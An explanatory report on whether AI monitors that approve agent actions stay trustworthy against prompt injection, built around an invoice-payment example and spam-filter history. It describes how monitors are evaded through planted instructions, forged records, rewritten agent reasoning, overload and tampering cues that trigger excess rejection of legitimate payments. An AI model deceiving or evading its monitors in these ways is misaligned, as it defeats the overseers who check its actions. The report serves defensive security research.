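# Can an AI monitor stay trustworthy when it must read attacker-controlled content?

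## What an agent monitor does and whose words it reads

An agent monitor is a model or program that inspects what an AI agent reads or does, then allows it, blocks it or reports it to a person. Companies run monitors because agents now handle email, money and computer systems with little human supervision, and some of the text they read comes from attackers. The monitor often has to read the same text to reach a verdict, which gives attackers a chance to mislead the monitor too.

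Most of today's agents are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Unlike a plain chatbot, an agent uses the model to carry out a task by calling tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The model writes a tool call, which is a request for an action. Ordinary software performs the action and returns a tool result, such as the text of a web page or a file. The model takes in the result and writes the next call, repeating this until the task is done. The transcript is the full record of the session, including the user's messages, the agent's own text, the tool calls and the tool results.

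A monitor reads all or part of the transcript. It can inspect a tool result before the agent sees it, inspect a tool call before the software performs it, or review the whole session afterwards, which is too late to stop a harmful payment. Agents work too fast, and there are too many of them, for people to do this job. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk in which the security researcher Ariel Fogel argued that attacks on agents can unfold in minutes or hours and that monitoring has to run at the same speed. Fogel also warned that simple lists of permitted commands had made some attacks easier, because the commands the agent needed were already on the list.

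### The invoice example

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the invoices in the firm's mailbox. Most come from suppliers the firm has used for years, but one is attached to an email from a stranger. By the end of the session, the transcript contains text by several authors.

| Text in the session | Who wrote it | Can the stranger's words get in? | What a monitor could use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
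| Standing instructions to the agent | The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent | No | To learn what the agent may do |
| "Pay the invoices in this mailbox" | The user | Only if the user pastes them in | To learn what the user wanted |
| The agent's plans and explanations | The agent | Yes, quoted or in paraphrase | To see the reason given for a payment |
| Tool calls: open an email, make a payment | The agent | Yes, as a payee's name, an amount or an account number | To see the action itself |
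| Tool results: emails from known suppliers | The suppliers, or someone using their accounts | Not normally | To compare a payment with a real bill |
| Tool result: the stranger's email and its attachment | The stranger | All of it is the stranger's | To find out where a payee came from |
| Tool result: confirmation of the payment | The payment service | Perhaps, in a reference line | To check what happened |

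Untrusted content is any text or data that someone other than the user and the operator could have written. This includes the emails from old suppliers. Calling a text untrusted implies nothing about whether it is honest.

The designer of a monitor has to decide which rows of the table to show it. If the monitor gets only the user's request and the tool calls, it has an instruction to pay invoices and a payment to an unfamiliar account. The payment could be fraud or a legitimate payment to a new plumber. The stranger's email might show which, but if the monitor reads it, the stranger has written part of the evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run monitors over agents, and they have not all made the same choice.

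Two of the authors in the table could be hostile. The more obvious one is the stranger, an outsider who controls an email, a web page or a file and nothing else in the session. The other is the agent, which may take an action nobody wanted because of a fault in its training, then explain the action in a way that makes it look routine. A monitor that relies on the agent's explanations is trusting the party it is supposed to check. The stranger is the main concern here, but the two problems can occur together. If the stranger's email has already steered the agent, the agent may argue for what the stranger wants in its next explanation, and the email can then influence a monitor that never sees it.

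### Prompt injection

The stranger's method is usually called prompt injection, which means placing text in untrusted content so that a model treats it as an instruction. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes rankings of software risks, counts any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, even when it comes from a legitimate user. The narrower case, in which the text arrives inside a web page, an email or a document, is often called indirect prompt injection, and it is the one that matters for the mailbox.

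Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, or short fragments of text. Fogel said in the talk reported by Poireault that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for different parts of that sequence. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) similarly write in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that applications combine the developer's instructions and third-party data in a single natural-language context, where nothing reliably separates the two. An operator can label the email as data, but the label is only more text, and the model may not give it the intended weight. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the problem cannot be solved once and then set aside.

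A successful injection makes a chatbot give a bad answer, but it can make an agent send a payment. The developer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, meets untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. The invoice agent has all three properties. Poireault also describes Meta's rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of them in any session that does not require human approval. Fogel called both ideas helpful but said neither is a complete defence, since researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the properties. The rule is also awkward for the bookkeeper, because an agent that cannot open strangers' emails or cannot send money out is not much use for paying invoices. Someone or something therefore has to approve the payments, and a monitor is the cheap option.

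Like the agent, a monitor built on a language model takes in its input as one token sequence, so it has the same weakness.

### Error rates, evasion and poisoning

A monitor can be wrong in two directions. It makes a false negative when it lets a harmful case through and a false positive when it blocks or flags a harmless one. The corresponding rates are shares of different totals:

- false-negative rate = harmful cases let through ÷ all harmful cases
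- false-positive rate = harmless cases blocked or flagged ÷ all harmless cases

The false-negative rate equals one minus the detector's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches. Neither this rate nor the false-positive rate means much without the other. For example, a monitor that blocks every payment has a false-negative rate of zero, but it also blocks all the legitimate payments.

When harmful cases are rare, even a very low false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked every match, partly by hand. The search flagged 20,350 pages, and 9,676 of them held a real injection. The other 10,674 were false positives. That is only about nine for every million harmless pages, but more than half of the alarms. Many such matches come from tutorials and news articles about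 prompt injection. Google ran a similar sweep and found that most matches from a naive search were of this harmless kind. The phrase search's false-negative rate is unknown, because measuring it would require finding the injections that contain none of the search phrases.

The errors described so far are accidental. Barreno, Nelson and their colleagues at Berkeley gave the standard account of how an adversary causes such errors on purpose in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), and expanded it in *The security of machine learning* (2010). They had spam filters and network intrusion detectors in mind, but their scheme applies to any detector that learns from examples. It sorts attacks along three axes.

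One axis, the attacker's influence, separates Causative attacks from Exploratory ones. A Causative attack, now more commonly called poisoning, corrupts the data from which a detector is trained or updated. An Exploratory attack leaves the training alone and exploits mistakes that the finished detector already makes. The more common term now is evasion, which means shaping an input so that the finished detector misclassifies it, though Exploratory also covers probing a detector merely to learn how it behaves. In the mailbox, a stranger who words an email so that the monitor passes a fraudulent payment is attempting evasion. A stranger whose emails enter the monitor's next round of training data and shift what it learns to accept is poisoning it.

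Attacks also differ in the kind of damage they aim to do. Integrity attacks aim to cause false negatives, so that something harmful gets in. Availability attacks aim to make the system unusable, usually by causing false positives. The 2010 paper gives the example of a merchant who wants a competitor's sales traffic blocked as an intrusion, and the 2006 paper notes that enough errors may force administrators to switch a detector off. A firm whose monitor held up half its genuine invoices would probably switch it off too, and the stranger's next email would then go unmonitored.

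The last axis is how specific the attacker's goal is. A Targeted attack needs one particular input to get through, such as a single bill to a single firm. An Indiscriminate attack succeeds if any input from a broad class gets through, as when someone sends bills to ten thousand firms and is satisfied if a few pay.

### What "trustworthy" means here

Here, a monitor is trustworthy if its stated error rates still hold when an adversary who knows about the monitor chooses the content. A monitor can easily be accurate on ordinary traffic without being trustworthy.

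Suppose a monitor missed 2 of 100 fraudulent payments in a test. Its false-negative rate of 2 per cent is an average over the frauds the testers happened to collect. An attacker who works out what the two missed cases had in common can send only emails of that type, and the same monitor may miss close to 100 per cent of them.

The test figure depends on what Barreno and colleagues call a stationarity assumption, that the data a detector processes in use come from the same distribution as the data it was trained on. Real data often break this assumption even without an attacker, but an attacker with some control over either set of data can break it deliberately. The researchers regard learning when an attacker can do this as the central problem of the subject.

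A monitor can be trustworthy by this definition and still make many errors. If it misses one fraud in five whatever the stranger writes, its owner can plan around that rate with payment limits or spot checks. A monitor that misses 1 per cent of frauds in testing but 60 per cent under attack is not trustworthy, and its owner may discover the higher rate only after losing money. Blocking good payments also counts as an error, because an adversary may want that as much as having a bad payment approved.

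In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as is standard in computer security, and doubted that keeping the training data secret would help much. They noted that a detector leaks information each time it reveals a refusal, since an attacker can use its responses to map what it accepts. They preferred overestimating the attacker to underestimating them. An adaptive attacker studies the defence in place and changes the attack in response, and the definition of "trustworthy" is written with this kind of attacker in mind.

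Even an adaptive attacker can control only some of the content. The stranger writes one email, cannot change the bookkeeper's request, and can affect the payment call only through the agent. Barreno and colleagues observe more generally that many settings restrict the inputs an attacker can produce. How tight the restriction is here depends a good deal on which rows of the table the monitor is given.

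### How common the attacks were in 2026

OWASP published the third version of its ranking of risks in language-model applications on August 4, 2026, and put prompt injection first, as it had in the earlier versions. Coker reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on the raw count of recorded incidents alone. It could still come first because the consensus of practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and the 6,639 recorded incidents for a quarter, according to *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026).

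OWASP argues that the count understates the risk because teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare, and the ranking cannot distinguish between the two explanations. It does show that people who defend these systems worry about prompt injection more than about anything else on the list.

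Searches of the web give a more direct view, and they found many attempts, most of them crude. The 9,676 pages that Khodayari and colleagues found amount to about eight per million addresses and sat on only 285 hosts. Site operators had written about four fifths of the injections. Many were meant to keep AI systems from copying a site's content or to find out whether a visitor was a bot, so they were not attacks on a user in the ordinary sense. The researchers also tested whether such text works by having 13 models summarise web pages in 5,200 trials. Smaller models that received a page as plain text complied in up to 8 per cent of trials. When the format kept the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

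Those are rates for ordinary traffic. The people who wrote the injections had mostly reused a few dozen stock templates and had not studied the models in the test. Google also saw little sophistication in its sweep, and little sign that attackers had adopted the stronger methods published by researchers. It did find 32 per cent more injections in its malicious category in February 2026 than in November 2025, and it expects attempts to become more numerous and more skilled as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper. Both teams searched public web pages, so neither would have found an email from a stranger to a bookkeeper.

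## How inspected content can change a monitor's verdict

A monitor has its own instructions, such as blocking any payment that does not match a real bill. Like the agent, it reads its instructions and the stranger's email as one token sequence, so it may mistake the stranger's sentences for instructions.

### Instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers largely solved it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares the two problems in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. Suppose a bookkeeping program looks up a supplier by pasting the name on an invoice into an SQL command. In an SQL injection attack, whoever writes the invoice puts SQL in place of the name. The database may run it, which can let the attacker read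 or change the firm's records.

The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank for the name and sends the name separately. The database treats the name as a value to search for and never as part of the command, so a hostile name leads only to a failed search.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank in a parameterised query, because it predicts each token from the whole of the text so far. David C accepts that marking the email as data, or training the model to give the operator's text priority, makes attacks harder, but these measures don't rule out the error the way a parameterised query does. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

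David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Ordinary confused deputies can be repaired, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The NCSC post also repeats a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Any monitor that reads untrusted content and can also approve actions breaks this rule. For example, a monitor that has read the stranger's email should not be able to approve a payment, because the stranger has no right to approve one.

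The stranger's email can change the monitor's verdict in four ways, and only one of them requires the monitor to mistake data for instructions. Even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would do little about the other three.

### Text the monitor obeys

In a prompt injection aimed at the monitor, an attacker adds an instruction to an email about what verdict any model reading it should give, and the monitor returns that verdict. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it.

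Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested monitors on a task much like the bookkeeper's. An agent proposed a payment, and each monitor compared it with one of three records: the invoice email, the company's own vendor record or the supplier's web portal. There were twelve monitors, one for each pairing of a record with one of four small open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral). Attack text could appear in one of the records or in the agent's note justifying the payment. All twelve monitors read the note.

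Hostile notes almost never got a fraud approved, succeeding in 1 of 4,320 verdicts in the first of two studies. They were much better at getting correct payments rejected. In the second study, each of the 38 notes written to sway particular models made Ministral reject at least half of the correct payments it targeted. Seventeen of them did the same to Qwen, nine to Llama and none to Gemma.

The difference may come from the task. An instruction to approve works only if the monitor disregards an account number that visibly does not match, while an instruction to block only has to raise a doubt. The monitors' prompt also included instructions to compare the payment field by field and to treat the evidence as data, and Zanolini thinks this prompt plausibly explains their good record on fraud. A monitor with a less specific prompt might do worse.

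### False evidence

An attacker can also lie about the facts without trying to change the monitor's instructions. An email might state that the supplier has changed banks, or that the finance director has already authorised the payment. The monitor then reasons correctly from a false premise and approves the payment for a sensible reason, as human clerks do when they are deceived in the same way.

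Zanolini tested monitors with a planted notice that the supplier's account had changed. In cases where the model read the affected record, the notice led Qwen to approve 48 per cent of frauds, Llama 45 per cent, Gemma 33 per cent and Ministral 1 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model, approved 42 per cent. Three leading commercial models of 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, approved none. But when the attacker replaced the account number in the record itself, all three approved the fraud. The payment matched the only document they had, so a more capable model would have approved it too.

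False evidence can also come from the agent, which matters if the stranger's email has already steered it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 records of agents working on websites and rewrote only the agents' stated reasoning, leaving their actions and the screenshots unchanged. Nine models then judged whether each task had succeeded. When the rewritten reasoning described progress that had not happened, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V judged failed tasks successful 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Warning the judges not to trust the agent's reasoning cut this increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

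### Content whose meaning the monitor misses

Sometimes the monitor misses decisive evidence in the content it inspects. The payee's name may differ by one letter from a real supplier's, or the line that reveals the fraud may be deep in a long attachment. The monitor then returns an ordinary approval, which gives nobody a reason to check again.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates the facts a monitor fails to use from those its input does not contain. Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful cases they block and the share of harmless cases they approve. Guessing scores 50 per cent. For any monitor that reads a single transcript,

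balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ × TV

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the harmful transcripts differ from the harmless ones as a group. It is 0 when the two groups look exactly alike and 1 when they never overlap. If forged bills look exactly like real ones, TV is 0, and no monitor can do better than guess from the bill alone.

Xu then measured how far real models fall short of the limit. An assistant answered a customer's question about a stored personal detail, but in the harmful cases it gave out another customer's detail. In the easiest version, the leaked detail was of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of a delivery address. TV was 1 in this version, and a 20-line program caught every leak. Nine language models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged only 60.9 per cent.

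The models fell short mostly because they didn't know what to look for. When Xu told them to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average score rose from 58.9 to 83.8 per cent. In another test, six models saw the true stored value and averaged 68.2 per cent. When they were also given an explicit rule for comparing the two values, all six got every case right. No adversary wrote these transcripts, so the results show ordinary oversights, which an attacker could seek out. They also suggest that an invoice monitor needs both the vendor record and a clear instruction to compare account numbers.

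### Content that makes the monitor refuse, stop or run out of room

A monitor can also fail to reach a verdict. Operators limit how long it may run and how much it may write, and a model can take in only so much text. An email with a huge or convoluted attachment may exceed these limits, and the software then applies a default verdict. The sender can get a payment through this way if the default is to approve, or delay payment of the firm's genuine bills if the default is to block.

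When a monitor is overloaded, neither allowing nor blocking by default is safe. In *From Shield to Target* (2026), one overloaded monitor passed malicious content it would normally block, while another with a 30-second limit and a default of blocking stopped 34 of an agent's 55 actions. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had already demonstrated attacks that turn a safeguard against legitimate users on earlier models.

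Caution can have the same effect as exhaustion. Zanolini added a line to the invoice email that looked like a trace of tampering but contained no instruction. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30 per cent of correct payments, reporting each time that all the fields matched but the evidence could no longer be trusted. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected none. Opus's reaction is easy to defend, since a careful clerk might also hold a payment if the bill looked tampered with, but it gives anyone who can add a line to the email a fair chance of delaying the payment.

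### What research on judges has measured

Researchers have studied these effects most in language models used as judges, which grade the output of other models. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, screened 863 works on the subject and reviewed 45 in detail. The table shows results from the reviewed studies for attacks on finished judges. Most of the judges date from 2023 or 2024, so the figures do not describe the models on sale in late 2026.

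| The judge's task | Judges attacked | Kind of attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score summaries and dialogue | Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 | Short phrases added to the text | Success rates up to about 70% |
| Pick the best of several answers | Four open models, including Llama 3 8B | Planted text, found by automated search | 89% to 99% success on average; about 40% for the best handwritten text |
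| Assess writing, code and arguments | Three small open models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Planted instructions | 50% to 68% success on the open models, 27% to 44% on the other two |
| Flag unsafe content | Ten judges, including Llama Guard, ShieldLM and GPT-4 | Characters that disrupt how the model splits up words | Detection down 12% on average; ShieldLM fell from 71.9% to 3.5% in one test |
| Grade translations, summaries, code and mathematics | Twelve models, including GPT-4o | Fifteen methods | About 70% success on GPT-4o for the strongest methods |

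The twelve-model study also found that judges were easier to mislead about translations than about mathematics or logic. This is mildly good news for the bookkeeper, because checking a payment against a bill is more like checking a sum than grading prose. Changing the wording of the judge's instructions shifted resistance by up to 40 percentage points, so a success rate applies only to the combination of model and prompt that was tested.

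A judge may accept an answer that contains almost nothing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this while using Qwen2.5-72B to reward another model for correct answers. The judge received a question, a reference answer and the model's response, and checked whether the response matched the reference. Training collapsed because the model learned to write only a stock opening phrase, which the judge kept marking as correct.

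The researchers then submitted ten near-empty responses, such as a single punctuation mark, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. They counted every acceptance as a false positive, but for a monitor, letting through something it should reject is a false negative. On average, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6 per cent, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, GPT-4o 14.6 per cent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6.0 per cent. Despite its low average, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 57.7 per cent of blank responses on a set of mathematics problems, compared with almost nothing on one set of general questions.

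Retraining fixed most of the fault. Zhao and colleagues cut 20,000 responses down to their first sentences, labelled them as incorrect, and trained Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary judging examples. Before any such training, the model accepted 12.6 per cent of the near-empty responses on average. Training on the ordinary examples alone reduced the average to 1.1 per cent, but the worst case was 11.5 per cent. Adding the shortened responses reduced the average to 0.1 per cent and the worst case to 2.9 per cent. The model trained on the full set still agreed with human graders about as well as the best judges in the comparison.

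The retraining set contained none of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of specific responses. But the ten test responses were fixed in advance, and an attacker who studied the retrained judge would look for new ones.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five votes was less reliable. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average from 66.8 to 50.9 per cent but raised the untreated Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 per cent. Hiding the question from the judge worked far better on mathematics, reducing Qwen2.5-72B's rate on one set from 87.6 per cent to zero. Al Masoud and colleagues attribute the original failure to judges answering the question themselves instead of assessing the response.

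These judges could be fooled even though they were accurate on ordinary material. Qwen2.5-72B's grades closely matched those of human graders on normal answers, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) found that a scoring model at the top of a standard ranking rated meaningless text higher than answers by GPT-5.

### Whether more capable models resist better

Some evidence suggests that more capable models are harder to mislead. In the table, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus resisted planted instructions better than the small open models did. In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models. Within the Claude 4.5 family, attack success rates fell as capability rose, from 1.3 per cent for Haiku to 1.0 for Sonnet and 0.5 for Opus.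 *AgentPerturb* (2026), which disturbed agents' inputs in controlled ways, found that the three most capable models it tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, lost on average less than half as much performance as the others.

In Zanolini's tests of the newest models, hostile notes written against the small models had no effect on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Zanolini then had DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite attacks for Opus, and none of the 640 test verdicts favored the attacker. Rewrites by a second model caused 11 of 320 correct payments to be blocked, all by making the email look tampered with. The search for attacks on Opus cost about $76, and a thief pursuing a large payment could spend far more.

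Across different developers, though, a model's capability is a poor guide to how often attacks on it succeed. In the competition, capability correlated only weakly with attack success (r = −0.31), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a hard science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 per cent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 per cent against Kimi. *INFUSE* (2026) found a success rate of 26.3 per cent against agents built on GPT-5, 12.6 per cent for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4 per cent for the small GPT-5 Nano. Xu detected no ordering by capability among nine monitors, although with so few models only a large effect would have shown.

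A model's size doesn't reliably predict its resistance either. Among the Qwen2.5 models that Zhao and colleagues tested, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) best combined accuracy and resistance, and the largest did worse. In Zanolini's tests, the hostile notes blocked 8 per cent of correct payments for Gemma, the smallest model, and 45 per cent for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. Qwen and Ministral are almost the same size, but the notes blocked 29 per cent of correct payments for one and 87 per cent for the other.

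Which of two models better resists hostile text can depend on where that text appears. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared 13 models in pairs and found that changing only where the injected text appeared reversed 44.9 per cent of the rankings. About half would reverse if resistance in one place were unrelated to resistance in another.

The best models of 2026 seem much harder to command through planted text than their predecessors, probably more because of training aimed at the problem than because of general capability. Dziemian and colleagues also credit the model family and its training. However, a forged record misled the strongest models as reliably as the weakest.

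### Whether a monitor shares the agent's weaknesses

Many firms would find it easiest to build the monitor on the same model as the agent, but an email that misleads one may then mislead the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some general evidence for this concern. When two models both answer a question wrongly, they tend to choose the same wrong answer, and this tendency is stronger if they come from the same developer or are both accurate.

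In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of an action, both in a fresh conversation and as a follow-up in the conversation where the model had just taken it. The models were more lenient in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve code that had complied with a prompt injection.

The bias was strongest when the model had actually produced the action, so tests on a fixed set of examples can make such a monitor look better than it will be in use. Telling a model that it had written the action made little difference. Starting a fresh conversation largely avoided the bias, so an operator can use the same model to act and to monitor, and limit this bias by running the monitor in a separate session.

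Using another developer's model as the monitor gives less protection than one might expect. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on all their models. Attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked on the same model again at least half the time. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. Choosing a monitor that is harder to mislead than the agent may therefore matter more than choosing one from a different developer. However, the competition tested agents, and an email that makes an agent act may not persuade a monitor to approve the action.

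Using several different models together can help. In one of the studies that Al Masoud and colleagues reviewed, committees of seven differently built models cut attack success to between 10 and 19 per cent. Zanolini's results suggest that what the members read matters even more. How often attacks misled both monitors in a pair correlated strongly with whether they read the same record (rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.70 in the two studies), but hardly at all with whether they used the same model family (−0.10 and 0.01). The set-up partly explains the strong correlation, because a forged record can mislead only the monitors that read it. It does not explain the near-zero correlations for model family, which count against the idea that using the same model family is the main danger.

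Zanolini therefore tried approving a payment only when the monitors in favour had read at least two different records. This rule blocked 0.9 per cent of correct payments, compared with 7.4 per cent for the best method of counting votes. Both let through about 0.1 per cent of frauds. However, one hostile note still caused the rule to block a correct payment, because the only monitors left in favour had all read the same record, the invoice email. Zanolini fixed this by adding an ordinary program that compares the payment with the vendor record. Persuasive text has no effect on the program, although a forged vendor record would. The stranger in the bookkeeper example can write an email but cannot normally edit the firm's vendor record.

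## Spam filters and senders who adapt to them

The stranger's invoice has to get past a spam filter before the bookkeeper's agent or its monitor can read it. Spam filters have dealt with hostile senders since the 1990s. Spam grew from about 10 per cent of email in 1998 to as much as 80 per cent by 2007, but by then only a small fraction of it reached inboxes. Filters that learned from the words in a message blocked much of the spam, but spammers soon learned to mislead them, and defenders had to look for evidence beyond the words.

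### How a statistical filter scores a message

Many early filters used hand-written rules. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) describes spending six months writing them. The first rules were easy to write. Looking for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of Graham's spam and flagged only 1.2 per cent of legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail.

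A filter can instead learn from examples, as Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, proposed. Their method, naive Bayes, counts how often each word appears in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence from the words in a new message:

log odds of spam = log [P(spam) ÷ P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)]

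The first term, the prior, reflects how much mail is spam. P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. A word raises the score if it is more common in spam than in legitimate mail, and lowers it if it is less common. The method is "naive" because it treats words as independent evidence, although words such as "replica" and "watches" tend to appear together.

Suppose a message reads "Cheap replica watches today". The figures below are invented and use base-2 logarithms, so each point doubles the odds that the message is spam.

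| Evidence | Share in spam | Share in legitimate mail | Ratio | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 80% of all mail | 20% of all mail | 4 | +2 |
| "cheap" | 8% | 1% | 8 | +3 |
| "replica" | 3.2% | 0.2% | 16 | +4 |
| "watches" | 4% | 0.5% | 8 | +3 |
| "today" | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4,096 | +12 |

The odds are 4,096 to 1, a probability of 99.98 per cent. Sahami and colleagues blocked a message only if its probability of being junk exceeded 99.9 per cent, which is just under 10 points on this scale. They chose such a high threshold because losing a legitimate message is usually far worse for the user than seeing junk. This message exceeds the threshold, so the filter blocks it.

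Sahami and colleagues trained their filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 later ones. Using words alone, it missed 5.7 per cent of the junk and blocked 6.6 per cent of the legitimate mail. They then added about 35 typical phrases and 20 other features, such as the type of domain the sender used and the time the message arrived. The filter now missed 1.7 per cent of the junk and blocked no legitimate mail. Most of the improvement came from the non-text features.

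The filter did less well in a trial on all of one user's mail for a week. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages, missing 20 per cent, and blocked 3 of 177 legitimate ones. One of the three was a junk message that someone had forwarded with a comment about it.

Graham's filter used only the fifteen most telling words or other fragments in each message. It learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, all from Graham's own mail, and let through fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives. Graham thought each user should have a separate filter, partly because this would make it hard for spammers to tune their messages. Graham often received mail about the programming language Lisp and had never seen the word in spam, so the word worked almost like a password. But one spam got through because it happened to mention several other programming languages and the surname of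 one of Graham's friends.

### Adding innocent words

A spammer can produce the same effect on purpose. Suppose the sender of the watch advertisement adds the words "meeting" and "attached". If "meeting" appears in 1 per cent of spam and 4 per cent of legitimate mail, it lowers the score by 2 points. If "attached" appears in 2 per cent of spam and 4 per cent of legitimate mail, it lowers the score by 1 more. The score falls from 12 to 9, the odds of spam fall to 512 to 1, and the probability falls to 99.8 per cent. The filter now delivers the message, although the advertisement has not changed.

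In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) measured how many words a spammer would need to add to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. One filter used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also gives each word a weight but chooses the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Both blocked 10 per cent of the mail labelled legitimate, a high rate that partly reflects labelling mistakes. At that setting, the maximum entropy filter missed 31 per cent fewer spam messages than naive Bayes.

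The table shows how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the spammer can do | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess from public collections of text | 112 | 149 |
| Send a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than naive Bayes on ordinary mail, but much easier to evade once the spammer could test messages against it. It gave a few words very large weights, so a spammer who found those words needed few others. When Lowd and Meek trained a version with smaller weights, attacks needed 60 to 100 per cent more words, but that version was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

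Adding random dictionary words to a message did not help the spammer, because so many spammers had already tried it that the words made the message look more like spam.

Retraining worked in the same way, by making overused words less useful to spammers. Lowd and Meek let the spammer add up to 100 words to each message. The attacks reduced the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter caught by 63 to 87 per cent, and the amount that the maximum entropy filter caught by more than 99 per cent. They then retrained each filter with 5,000 more messages, in which the spam contained the added words. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam as before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

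Retraining worked well against a spammer who keeps using the same words, but the experiment did not test the retrained filters against a new word list, because the retraining messages and the final test drew on the same lists. Lowd and Meek acknowledged that retraining works only if defenders can do it faster than spammers find new words, which they said they assumed and hoped was the case.

They expected two other defences to work less well. A filter could look for lists of unrelated words, but a spammer can work the words into plausible prose. It could also give inconsistent answers to confuse a spammer who is testing it, but the spammer can repeat the tests and average the results. The deliberate errors also make the filter worse for everyone else.

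### Anticipating the sender

Lowd and Meek's filters responded to an attack only after it had happened. A year earlier, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, had tried to build a filter that anticipates the sender. They treated filtering as a game between two players with different costs. The filter's owner gains from each correct decision, loses from each mistake and may also pay to collect evidence. The sender gains when a spam message gets through but pays for every change made to it:

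sender's payoff = value of the filter's verdict to the sender − cost of the changes

The sender therefore looks for the changes that bring the score below the threshold with the least loss of value, and makes them only if getting the message through is worth more than that loss. In the watch example, the original message is slightly more than 2 points over the threshold. Adding "meeting" takes off exactly 2, so the sender needs to add "attached" as well. If each added word loses the sender 1 unit of value and getting the message through is worth 20, the sender will add both.

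A filter that knows these costs can work backwards. When it receives the longer message, it considers which spam messages a sender would have turned into this one. It then adds up their probabilities:

P(message received | spam) = Σ P(original | spam), over every original that the sender would turn into this message

The original watch advertisement is one of them, so the filter rates the longer message as more likely to be spam. In effect, the filter learns to penalize messages that contain just enough innocent words to pass.

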